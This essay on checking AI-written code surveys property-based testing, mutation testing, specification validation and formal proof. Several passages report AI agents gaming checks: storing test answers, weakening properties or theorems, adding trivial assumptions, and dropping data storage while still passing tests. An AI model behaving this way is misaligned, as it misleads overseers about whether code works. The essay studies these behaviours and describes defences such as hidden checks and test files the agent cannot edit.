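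Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the user wanted. That label is probably too broad. In some cases the agent clearly exploited the tests, for instance by storing their answers. But an agent that tries to build a working database can also fail to make its features work together, which could also explain why weaker models have larger gaps. Either way, a supervisor who saw only the visible results would have greatly overestimated the programs.

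This evidence is indirect, because SpecBench uses example tests. Properties might narrow the gap. An input generator that builds random database queries could combine joining and grouping in thousands of ways, and a property could compare each result with that of an established database. The agent could read this whole test and still have no easy way to pass it without making the features work together. But if the generator produced only one feature at a time, the test would have the same weakness as SpecBench's visible tests.

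### Hidden checks and control over changes

A supervisor can hide the test inputs, some of the properties, or both from the agent. To hide the inputs, the supervisor only has to rerun the test with new random ones after the agent has finished. This catches a program that stored answers to earlier inputs, but it doesn't make up for weak properties. Hiding some properties also protects against a program that satisfies only the visible ones. For a sorting function, the agent might see the order property while the supervisor keeps the permutation property for the final check.

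Hiding properties has a drawback, since the agent can't use them to correct its code. In experiments by He and colleagues, models repaired more programs when they learned which property their code had violated. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent most properties and hold back a few for deciding whether to accept the code. The hidden properties should follow from the request, as SpecBench's hidden tests do, or a program that meets the request could fail for breaking a rule that nobody had stated. They also become less useful if the supervisor reports each failure and lets the agent try again, because the agent gradually learns what they require.

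These checks don't help if the agent can change them. An agent with access to the test files can make a failing test pass by weakening the property, narrowing the input generator or discarding the inputs that fail. The change may be justified, since AI-written properties are often wrong, but a report that shows only passes and failures looks the same either way. As with contracts on an agent's actions, the version of the tests used to decide whether to accept the code should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

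The agent still needs a way to object to a wrong property. It could propose a change and attach a counterexample, such as the input [0, 0] with the output [0] for the function that removes duplicates. The supervisor then only has to decide whether that output is right, which is much easier than judging the whole property. If the output is right, the property needs to change; otherwise, the code does.

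## How can the properties themselves be checked?

A property is a short program and can contain mistakes like any other. Human reviewers find only some of them. In Kaufman and Murali's study, participants missed about half of the incorrect postconditions. Properties can also be tested automatically, by running them on correct and incorrect outputs or on programs with planted faults.

A property-based test can go wrong in four ways. The table shows them for a sorting function.

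| Defect | Example | Effect | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The test checks only the order | Some wrong programs pass | Wrong outputs, mutants |
| Too strong | Each element must be strictly smaller than the next | Some correct programs fail | Right outputs |
| About the wrong thing | The test requires ascending order, but the user wanted descending | The program the user wanted fails, and another passes | An example from someone who knows what the user wanted |
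| Not exercised | The test discards every list with a repeated element | Faults involving repeats pass | Counts of the generated inputs, mutants |

A property about the wrong thing is usually both too weak and too strong. It has its own row because many automatic checks compare the property with the code, so they can miss the error when both reflect the same misreading of what the code should do.

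### Trying a property on examples

The simplest check is to try the property on a few inputs for which someone already knows the right output. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, built this check into LeetProof, a system in which AI models write a specification, then a program, then a proof that the two match. Before any code exists, LeetProof runs three tests on the specification for each example:

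1. The precondition must admit the input.
2. The postcondition must accept the right output.
3. The postcondition must reject every other output.

If the example is right, the specification is too strong when either of the first two tests fails and too weak when the third fails.

One task is to decide whether a list is a rotated version of a sorted list, as [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] is. In such a list there is at most one "drop", a place where an element is smaller than the one before it. (The last element counts as coming before the first.) In Python, a draft specification from the paper would look like this:

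```python
def drops(nums):
    return sum(nums[i] < nums[i - 1] for i in range(len(nums)))

def pre(nums):
    return len(nums) > 1

def post(nums, result):
    return not result or drops(nums) <= 1
```

The last line means "if the result is true, the list has at most one drop". The example is the list [1, 2, 3], for which the right answer is `True`. The list has more than one element, so the first test passes. It has one drop, from 3 back to 1, so the postcondition accepts `True` and the second test passes. The third test checks the wrong answer, `False`, and the postcondition accepts that too, because it only restricts true results. A program that always answers `False` would satisfy this specification on every list.

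Changing "if" to "if and only if" repairs it:

```python
    return result == (drops(nums) <= 1)
```

Now the postcondition rejects `False` for [1, 2, 3]. The draft's precondition is also wrong, because it excludes one-element lists, which the task allows. The example [1, 2, 3] can't reveal this mistake, but an example such as [5] would fail the first test.

A function that returns true or false has only one wrong output to try. For numbers and lists, LeetProof tries random values and small changes to the right output, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list, so it can miss a wrong output that the postcondition accepts.

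Feng and colleagues also applied the three tests to the reference specifications in two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. The tests found 13 problems in VERINA, in nine minutes on a laptop, and 18 in CLEVER. Using an AI prover to compare VERINA's reference specifications with LeetProof's own revealed three more problems and took about eight hours. That makes 34 problems in 350 tasks, or roughly 10%. In 28 of them, the postcondition was too weak. The benchmarks' creators acknowledged 33, and the other was still under review.

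The tests can catch only the errors that the examples expose. Three of LeetProof's own specifications were wrong in rare cases. One, for instance, applied an input limit to the output as well. No test failed, because all the examples stayed within the specifications' extra limits.

### Invalid inputs and wrong outputs

LeetProof's tests don't check that the precondition rejects invalid inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) adds such inputs as a fourth kind of example. It illustrates the four kinds with a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

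| Example | Correct verdict | A mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] as input | Accept | The precondition forbids repeated elements |
| The list [3, 2, 3] as input | Reject | The precondition checks only the length |
| Output −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accept | The postcondition does not allow −1 |
| Output 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Reject | The postcondition allows any position that holds a 20 |

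Realistic wrong outputs are hard to invent, so Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants try to break each other's solutions. When a participant submits an input that makes someone's program fail, that program's output can serve as a realistic wrong output. Inputs that the site rejects serve as examples of invalid inputs. The researchers collected 581 tasks this way, with an average of 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs per task.

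GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and correct output for 77% of the tasks, but only 58% of its specifications also rejected every invalid input and wrong output. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, the figures were 82% and 78%.

Asking an AI model to judge the specifications worked less well than running them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own incorrect specifications, it approved 49 (26%). But it could often write a correct program for a task it had specified wrongly. Of 187 such tasks with only one correct output per input, it solved 153 in Python. A supervisor could therefore run the model's program on some inputs and check whether the specification accepts the outputs. If the specification rejects an output, at least one of the two is wrong.

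Negative examples can also help a model correct itself. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* describes four programs whose preconditions were too weak or whose postconditions were wrong, although the code had passed a formal proof. After Claude Opus 4.5 received the results of tests that were supposed to fail, it corrected all four.

### When several outputs are right

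LeetProof's third test works only when each input has exactly one right output. In bin packing, several packings can use the fewest possible bins. If the example lists only one of them, the postcondition must reject the others to pass the test, which would make it too strong.

Two of LeetProof's own specifications also contained rules that the task did not, such as how to break a tie. A correct program that broke ties differently would fail. Feng and colleagues attribute the extra rules to a preference for specifications that allow only one answer.

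There are several ways around the problem:

- **Compare only what is unique.** For bin packing, that is the number of bins, so the third test would try only packings with a different number.
- **Use a trusted checker.** Codeforces has a program for each problem that decides whether an output is right. Agarwal and colleagues used its verdicts to sort outputs into right and wrong ones before testing any specification.
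- **Measure a share.** Lahiri suggests altering right outputs at random and measuring what fraction the specification rejects. If one altered packing in ten happens to be right, a perfect specification scores 90%. The score can rank specifications for the same task, but 100% is no longer the target.

*SpecRL* (2026) also measures the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects, but it has an AI model propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might plausibly accept, such as off-by-one results. It uses only programs with one possible output for each input, so an altered output can't also be correct.

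### Mutation testing

Examples test a property directly, while mutation testing does so by changing the program. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy, or "mutant". A mutant is "killed" if a test fails and survives otherwise. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Here is a small sorting function:

```python
def insertion_sort(xs):
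    ys = []
    for x in xs:
        i = 0
        while i < len(ys) and ys[i] < x:
            i += 1
        ys.insert(i, x)
    return ys
```

It takes the elements one at a time and inserts each into `ys`, just before the first element that is not smaller. The table shows six mutants and whether a property-based test would kill them, assuming the test tries a good variety of lists.

| Change | Effect | Order property | Permutation property |
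|---|---|---|---|
| `ys[i] > x` instead of `ys[i] < x` | Sorts in descending order | Killed | Survives |
| `i = 1` instead of `i = 0` | Never moves the first element | Killed | Survives |
| `ys.insert(i, x)` deleted | Returns an empty list | Survives | Killed |
| `xs[1:]` instead of `xs` in the `for` line | Loses the first element | Survives | Killed |
| `or` instead of `and` | Crashes on any list that isn't empty | Killed | Killed |
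| `ys[i] <= x` instead of `ys[i] < x` | None | Survives | Survives |

The order property and the permutation property each kill three of the six mutants, for a score of 50%. Together they kill five, for a score of 83%. Surviving mutants can also help identify a missing property. Two of the three that survive the order property lose elements, which suggests that the permutation property is also needed.

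The last mutant puts an element after its equals instead of before them. With integers, the resulting list is the same, so the mutant is called "equivalent" and no correct property can kill it. Leaving it out raises the combined score to 5 out of 5. But if the function sorted a shop's orders by price, the change would affect which of two orders with the same price came first. The mutant would no longer be equivalent, and its survival would show that the properties don't specify how to handle ties.

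No algorithm can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent, so someone often has to read the surviving mutants. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, the language with a built-in proof tool. A mutant survived if Dafny could still prove that it met the specification. The researchers examined 284 survivors by hand and found five weak specifications.

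A mutation-based score can be hard to interpret. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper and lower case. An empty specification scored 0.09 because the proof tool couldn't verify one of the mutants for an unrelated reason. An AI-written specification scored 0.36, but the score didn't show that it needed a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition.

### Proving that a specification is weak

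If a surviving mutant gives a different output from the original on some valid input, this proves that the specification allows two different answers. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such mutants in *DafnyCert*. Their tool looks for mutants that Dafny can prove correct, then uses Hypothesis to run each one and the original on up to 200 valid inputs.

One specification was for a function that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition only required the result to be at least 0. The tool replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. The original function returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

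The tool can also show that a specification is strong by proving that the specification allows at most one output for each input. It settled 91% of 3,910 specifications automatically, and the researchers settled the rest with additional work.

The results contradicted many existing labels. In one collection, 359 specifications were labelled "strong" only because someone had asked an AI model for a strong specification, and 252 of them (70%) turned out to be weak. People had labelled the other collection by hand, and 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong (10%) were weak.

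Silva and colleagues also provide evidence about the reliability of ordinary mutation scores. For 324 specifications, their tool could not prove whether the specification was strong or weak, so it gave only a score. Of the 72 that were strong, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Another 21 of the 324 were weak but scored 100%, because none of the mutants tried exposed the weakness. The 324 were the hardest cases, so scores are probably more reliable on average.

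"Strong" here means only that the specification allows exactly one output per input. A bin-packing specification that correctly accepts every best packing would count as weak. One specification in the hand-labelled collection was strong by this definition but wrong for the task.

### An agent that looks for loopholes

Most mutation tools change a program without regard to its purpose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, instead had an AI agent write wrong programs designed to get past a given property. Their system, PROBE, works as follows:

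1. A planning agent reads a Python function, its documentation and related functions. It proposes a property and cites the evidence for it.
2. A second agent turns the property into a Hypothesis test, and the system runs it on the function.
3. If the test fails, a third agent, the validator, decides whether the test, the property or the function is wrong. If it blames the function, the system writes a bug report.
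4. If the test passes, the validator writes a wrong version of the function that it expects to pass too.
5. The system runs the test on the wrong version. If it passes, the planner has to propose a stronger property that excludes this version. This can happen up to three times.

The paper illustrates the difference with a function that marks the first and last items in a list. The researchers planted a bug that marks every item as last. Without PROBE, a model wrote tests that checked the number of items and whether the first was marked as first, and the buggy function passed. PROBE's property required the number of "first" marks plus the number of "last" marks to be exactly 2, which caught the bug. The property is still too weak, because a function that swapped the two marks would also satisfy it.

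On 695 mutants of 82 functions, PROBE raised Qwen3-Next-80B's mutation score from 68.2% to 78.0%. The gains were 5.0 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.2 with GPT-5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.8% without PROBE. In a separate comparison, switching off the search for wrong programs lowered PROBE's score by 7 to 12 points, so this step accounts for much of the benefit. For Qwen, the full system cost about three times as much as asking the model directly.

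Stronger properties could also raise more false alarms. Three doctoral students examined 20 tests from each of four systems. They judged all 20 of Claude Code's tests valid and 19 of PROBE's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged 13 and 14 tests valid for the two simpler systems.

PROBE's one invalid test came from misreading the documentation of a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The documentation says that the function returns "<" if a < b, which PROBE took to mean that x² should come before x³. But the function compares expressions only by broad classes of growth rate, and all powers of x are in the same class. Looking for loopholes would not have revealed this mistake, because the validator uses the same documentation to decide what counts as a wrong program.

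The bugs PROBE found in widely used Python libraries led to 56 reports. Maintainers confirmed 45 of the bugs and had fixed 32 by the time of the paper. They resolved five of the confirmed ones by changing the documentation. One bug was in a cryptography library, which converted a name containing a space into text that it could not read back. Li and colleagues checked the reports by hand and submitted only the convincing ones, so these figures don't show how many false alarms PROBE raises. They also didn't test how many of the bugs PROBE would have found without the search for wrong programs.

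### Changing the specification instead of the program

One can also leave the program alone and make the specification stricter. If the program satisfies the stricter version as well, the original may have demanded too little. Suppose the specification of a function that returns the larger of two numbers contains a slip:

```python
assert m >= a or m >= b
```

Replacing `or` with `and` gives a stricter condition, which a correct function also satisfies. That should prompt the author to recheck the original condition and notice that a function returning the smaller number would pass it. The stricter version is still too weak, since it accepts 1,000 as the larger of 2 and 3. Fixing that requires a separate condition, which a small change to the existing one can't supply.

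This is one of three methods in *IronSpec* by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), who looked for mistakes in the specifications of six real systems that already had formal proofs. They found ten:

- **A sanity check** led to five. It reads the specification without running anything and warns if the postconditions ignore some of the inputs or leave part of the output unconstrained. Two of the five mistakes were in an encryption library from Amazon's cloud service. Its specification would have accepted an `Encrypt` function that returned a single zero byte for every message.
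- **Small proofs about examples** led to three. For a sorting function, such a proof might show that the specification rejects [42, 500] as the result for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove the opposite, which would confirm the mistake.
- **Stricter specifications** led to two. One was in a file server, whose specification allowed some operations to return an error every time.

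The three mistakes that the small proofs revealed were all in one blockchain protocol, and they partly hid each other. The specification gave an attacker too little freedom in one respect and too much in another. When the researchers corrected only the first mistake, the safety proof failed.

Across all the specifications the researchers tested, 61 stricter versions survived. They judged 13 of these to be false alarms, because the extra freedom in the original was intended. Someone had to understand each system well enough to decide this, and the researchers conclude that human intuition is "always the final oracle". For the file server, the whole process took them one to two hours, though they were not experts on it.

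### Checking the input generator

A mutant can also survive because the test never tried an input that exposes it. To check for this, the tester can run the mutant on an input that makes it go wrong and apply the property to the result by hand. If the property rejects the result, it is strong enough to catch the mutant, and the test missed it because of the inputs it tried.

Counting the inputs reveals such gaps without a mutant. In Hypothesis, the function `event` attaches a label to each run. Here it is in the quicksort test that discards every list with a repeated element:

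```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_qsort(xs):
    assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))
    event("repeats" if len(set(xs)) < len(xs) else "no repeats")
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

With an extra option, Hypothesis prints how often each label occurred. Here every run that gets past `assume` has the label "no repeats", so the supervisor can see that the test never tried a list with a repeat.

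Another useful measure is the share of candidate inputs that satisfy the precondition, because even a good property checks nothing without valid inputs. When Silva and colleagues generated inputs from the input types alone, the median share was 11.8%, and they found no valid input for 478 of the 3,910 programs. After they built common conditions, such as "the list is sorted", into the input generators, the median rose to 100%, and the number of programs for which they found no valid input fell to 139.

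Even if all of an input generator's inputs are valid, they could lack variety, for example if they are all empty lists. A generator can also miss a bug without discarding any inputs. Jing and colleagues designed the bugs in PBT-Bench so that Hypothesis' default inputs would almost never trigger them.

Input generators can also produce invalid inputs, which cause false alarms. Hughes therefore checks the generator with a property requiring every search tree it produces to obey the ordering rule.

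### What the checks rely on

Every check on a property compares it with something else, which could also be wrong.

| Check | What it relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The expected outputs | Mistakes in cases without an example |
| Mutation testing | The current program | Misreadings that the program and the property share |
| PROBE | The documentation, and a model's judgement of which programs are wrong | The model's own misreadings |
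| Stricter specifications | The current program, and a person's judgement of the survivors | Conditions that are missing altogether |
| Counts of inputs | The labels that the author chose | Kinds of input that nobody thought to count |

The ambiguous request to remove duplicates shows how a mistake can get past all of these checks. Suppose the model's program keeps one copy of each number, but the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely. The model also writes a specification that accepts the program's output and rejects every other output, and an input generator that produces plenty of repeats. The test then kills every mutant that isn't equivalent to the program. If the model writes the examples too, they will agree with the specification.

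One example from the user would expose the mistake. If the user gave the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and the expected output [1, 3, 4], the specification would fail LeetProof's second test. Automatic checks can therefore do most of the checking and leave the person a few concrete questions to answer.

Even then, some mistakes go undetected. A user's examples cover only the situations the user thought of, and they usually show only the output. If nobody thought to ask whether a login function also writes passwords to a log file, no property will cover it. Mutation testing won't reveal the omission either, unless a mutant happens to change what goes into the log and someone investigates why it survived.

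## What do properties offer between running code and proving it correct?

A supervisor who trusts a property still has to decide how thoroughly to check the code against it. Testing a hundred random inputs may be enough, or it may be worth having an AI system prove the property for every input. The table lists the options, roughly in order of how many inputs they cover.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What it assumes | What it costs |
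|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | It did not crash on the inputs tried | Nothing about the right answer | Almost nothing |
| Example tests | The output is right for each chosen input | The expected outputs are right | Someone has to work out each expected output |
| Assertions and contracts | The condition has held on every checked call so far | The condition is right, and the checks are on | Running time, and the first failure affects a real user |
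| Property-based tests | The property held on every input tried, so failures on similar inputs are probably rare | The property is right, and the input generator reaches the inputs that matter | Writing the property and the generator, plus seconds or minutes of computing |
| Exhaustive checking up to a size limit | The property holds for every input within the limit | The property is right. Nothing follows for larger inputs | Computing time, which grows very quickly with the limit |
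| Formal proof | The property holds for every valid input | The property is right, the proof's model matches the real program and its surroundings, and the proof checker works | Finding the proof, and repairing it when the code or the property changes |

The number of inputs a method covers does not determine how strong the property is. One could prove the order property for the faulty quicksort on every input, but a few random tests of the permutation property would expose its fault.

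Exhaustive checking is impractical for most programs, but it can be practical for a function with a small input. A function that takes one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Trying every 32-bit number takes about 72 minutes at a million tests per second. The result is as general as a proof, and it applies to the real program instead of a model of it.

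### One statement, three kinds of check

Property-based testing, exhaustive checking and proof can all start from the same condition. In Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they can even use the same text. This is the specification of sorting:

```lean
theorem qsort_sorts (xs : List Int) :
    (qsort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (qsort xs).Perm xs := by
  plausible
```

The first line introduces an arbitrary list of integers, `xs`. The second states the order property and the permutation property, joined by ∧, which means "and". In the last line, `plausible` runs a testing library that draws random lists and looks for a counterexample. For the faulty quicksort, it would report a list such as [0, 0]. After repairing the function, the author can replace `plausible` with a proof without changing the first two lines. The author can also check the same condition exhaustively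 on every list up to some size.

*Formal*, a small tool built on Lean, combines random search, exhaustive search up to a limit, and proof. In one example, the puzzle of measuring 4 litres with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, the property is that neither jug ever holds more than its capacity. The tool tries every sequence of up to 10 moves, finds only 16 states, and confirms the property in each. It also proves the property in general. For other properties, it runs a random search first and reports any counterexample.

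It makes sense to test a property before trying to prove it, because nobody can prove a false statement and trying can take a lot of effort. *Quickstrom* (2022) cites earlier researchers who made this point, and others who used existing QuickCheck properties as specifications for proofs about Haskell code. When Feng and colleagues built LeetProof, the system that writes a specification, a program and a proof, they tried replacing its early tests with attempted proofs. This took far more time and money, even on simple tasks.

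### Can real property tests become theorems?

Most property-based tests are not written in Lean, so to prove a property from a Python test, someone has to translate both the property and the code. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) tried this with 7,413 different Hypothesis tests from 497 public code repositories. The developers who wrote these tests had no plans to prove anything, so the collection is a fair sample of ordinary practice.

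For each test, an AI agent received the function under test and the local functions it calls. The agent wrote a Lean version of the code and one theorem for each assertion, and left the proofs blank. If Lean rejected the result, the agent saw the error message and tried again.

This worked for 2,623 of the tests, or 35%. Many of these tests have several translations, which makes 9,415 proof problems in total. In 41% of these problems, the code is only a stub with the right name and types but no real content, so a proof about it shows nothing about the original program.

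The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 a random sample of 100 easy and 100 hard problems. On average, the models proved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. Another AI model had labelled 62% of all the problems as hard, so the models would prove about 57% of the whole collection on average. If that rate also held per test, roughly one in five of the original property tests would have a proof, including proofs about stubs.

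Some properties have no useful translation. A test might require a response within 100 milliseconds, but the Lean version of the code has no running time to measure. Databases, networks and clocks are also outside Lean. The agent replaced each with an unknown component, so the theorem has to hold however that component behaves. If a function has a side effect that its type doesn't show, such as storing results for later, the agent may miss it and translate the function as if it had none.

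Other translations succeed but change the meaning. One test concerned a collection of public warnings. In the Python program, a new warning replaces any earlier one with the same reference, and some messages delete warnings. The Lean version uses a plain list that only grows, so the resulting theorem is true but isn't about the program. The agent had not seen the real collection. It also missed the precondition that no two references are the same, which the developer had built into the input generator, outside the body of the test.

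A property written for testing can sometimes be proved later, but this did not work for most of these tests. The 35% is not a fixed limit, since the translation was automatic and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have surpassed. Developers can also make translation easier by stating preconditions next to the property instead of only in the input generator, and by separating calculations from code that uses a database or a clock.

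### How LeetProof proves a program

LeetProof avoids translation by writing the program inside Lean from the start. In the earlier task of recognising a rotated sorted list, the program counts the drops (places where the next element is smaller) and answers "true" if there is at most one. The proof then takes four steps:

1. An AI model proposes invariants for the loop. The main one is that after i steps, the counter equals the number of drops at the first i positions.
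2. LeetProof tests the invariants on random lists. If the model had written "is less than" instead of "equals", a random list would quickly refute it.
3. The system breaks the claim that the program is correct into smaller statements. For example, each pass through the loop must preserve the invariants, and the invariants must imply the postcondition when the loop ends. This program needs 18 such statements.
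4. Automatic proof tools settle as many as they can, here 14 of the 18. An AI model works on the other four and can split them into smaller steps.

Feng and colleagues tested LeetProof on 50 easy and medium programming problems using GPT-5.2, with a budget of $5 per problem for writing and proving the code. LeetProof fully proved 28 programs. When the same model wrote ordinary Lean code and proved it without LeetProof's intermediate steps, it fully proved 17.

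In another 18 cases, LeetProof wrote a program but ran out of money before finishing the proof. Aristotle, an AI system specialised in Lean proofs, later completed all 18. That makes 46 proved programs out of 50; for the other four, LeetProof never produced a program that passed its checks. A failed test comes with a counterexample that someone can examine, whereas an unfinished proof may mean either that the program is wrong or, as in these 18 cases, that the prover needed more time.

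### Proof rates in late 2026

AI systems have become much better at proof within a few model generations. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 159 Rust programs. A tool translated each program into Lean by fixed rules, and people wrote the specifications, so the agents only had to find the proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% within 100 tool calls per program, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%.

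Larger programs are still harder to prove correct. Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of the smaller programs and 50.0% of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. The next best agent, GPT-6 Sol, reached 18.9%. Part of the gap between agents comes from unfamiliarity with the translation tool's own library. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide to the library, with no solutions, its total rose from 17 proofs to 51.

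Whole projects are harder than single programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and prove 43 software repositories, each with many specifications. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the repositories. The unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants, so retrying each one separately would not have helped much.

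Existing proofs make new ones easier. *SeVerus* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects, where the best agent solved more than 80%. In its own experiments, success fell and costs rose as more of the proofs surrounding each task were removed. Published success rates may therefore be too optimistic for a project that has no proofs yet.

Developers can also train models directly on proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which the reward depends on a program verifier. The share of tasks with verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. The training also included an audit that could overrule the verifier, since a model can satisfy a verifier without doing the task.

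The largest verification projects now cover software that many people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof about the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

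The Anthropic project is also the best example so far of turning tests into proofs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had code that feeds it random data. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction in a typical program.

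This succeeded where *FVSpec* mostly failed, partly because the property is so simple. "No memory errors" means the same thing for every library, so nobody has to work out what the library is for. The guarantee is very strong, but the property is weak, because a library can satisfy it and still return wrong answers.

### Does cheap proof make testing unnecessary?

The best argument for replacing tests with proofs is that a proof covers every input, including one that only an attacker would choose, such as the secret password in the earlier login example. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One allowed certain inputs to overflow a memory area in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

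Proof could also make it safer to let AI agents change code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. Its developers proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, whatever the data and settings. An agent can then try many ways to make the program faster, and Lean will reject any version that the agent can't prove has the same property.

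Lorica also mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A proof would have prevented this, but only if the specification said that data must be stored. A property-based test of the same requirement would almost certainly have caught it too. The problem was the missing requirement, which switching to proofs or property-based tests would not have supplied.

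#### A proof inherits its specification

LeetProof's tests showed that about a tenth of the specifications in two published benchmarks were defective. A program proved correct against such a specification can still be wrong on every input that the specification fails to restrict.

Even a correct specification may leave out something the user cares about. In five of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. It proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when it had to prove the original code. The new code gave the right answers, and the specification didn't cover speed. Anyone who ran the program on a large input would probably notice that it was slow.

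An Anthropic developer had Claude Opus 5.5 describe part of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run can't establish whether the code is correct. They also argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model.

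#### A proof is about a model

The repaired quicksort can crash even if a proof of it is correct. One can translate the function into Lean and prove that it sorts every list, but in Python it fails on a sorted list of 1,000 elements. This happens because each element adds a nested call, and Python by default stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls. The Lean model has no such limit. Hypothesis would probably miss this failure too, because it mostly generates short lists, but a single example test with a long sorted list would find it.

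Rounding causes similar gaps. Li and Wang's tool treats the computer's rounded decimal numbers as exact, since exact arithmetic is much easier to reason about. In the tool's model, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, but the usual 64-bit numbers on a real computer give a slightly larger result. A program that checks whether the sum equals 0.3 will therefore take the wrong branch. Li and Wang state that their proofs are about the idealised calculation.

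Proofs about the compiled program close part of this gap. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects both worked at the level of machine instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. Anthropic's proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, and a version compiled for another type of processor would need its own proof. They also depend on the processor behaving as documented.

#### Something always stays outside the proof

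Lean-zip is an example. Dougherty and colleagues cite Gopinathan's blog post "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug". Gopinathan fuzzed the verified library and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof about compression was still valid because it never covered the runtime.

The authorization system in Kim's keynote had the same structure. Its core logic had a formal proof before Kim's team began testing. The team tested the whole system to check the proof's assumptions about how the core interacts with other software. The tests found problems that the developers fixed before release.

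Proving code correct also requires trusting the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false statement, and could have others. A more common risk is that an AI system weakens the theorem or adds an assumption that makes it trivial. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Li and Wang used a separate program that rejects a proof if the agent altered the theorem or added assumptions. That works when a person has fixed the theorem in advance, but not when the agent also writes the theorem.

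If a proof covers the real code and the right property, testing the same function on more random inputs adds little. Tests are still useful for checking the parts that the proof leaves out, and for checking whether the specification describes what people want.

### Proving and testing the same property

In the keynote, Kim proposes proving each property on a model of the system and also testing it on the real one. *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing* (Lee, Wu and Kim, 2026) applies this approach to Apache Spark, which splits large datasets across many computers. An AI model proposed 400 properties. One was that a table has at least as many rows as its largest group. Some of the proposed properties were false, so the proofs and tests also had to identify which ones were true.

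Many of these properties have the same structure, so the researchers wrote a proof template and a test template for each of four families to reduce the work of proving and testing them. The agent filled in the details and proved one fact about a single arbitrary table. A theorem the researchers had already proved then extended this fact to every sequence of operations on the data. The agent proved 136 properties with the templates and 90 without them.

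| | Test passed | Test found a counterexample | No usable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proved** | 130 | 1 | 5 |
| **Not proved** | 251 | 5 | 8 |

The most informative case is a property that the agent proved and a test refuted. If you take the negative numbers in an array and remove every value that also occurs in the original array, nothing should be left. This is true for every list in Lean, but in Spark a cell that should contain an array can be empty, and then the property fails. The proof was valid, but the Lean model had left out empty cells. Without the test, the researchers would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

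Most of the properties, 251 in all, had only a passing test. Of these, 107 involved features that the Lean model did not include, and proof attempts for another 138 ran out of budget. For the other six, Lean accepted a proof that did not establish the intended property. The researchers found such proofs by reading every one that Lean accepted. Some replaced the relation in the property with one that is always true, such as "P or not P".

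Tests were also much cheaper to write. A proof attempt cost between $0.42 and $1.03 on average, depending on the family, and writing a test cost between $0.03 and $0.15. But the researchers ran each test only 20 times. By the rule for clean runs, that puts an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, so many of the 251 could still be false in rare cases. Running each test more times would be an easy improvement.

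If a proof and a test agree, that is good evidence that the model matches the real system, at least on the inputs tried. They can still agree when the request was misread, because both start from the same statement of the property.

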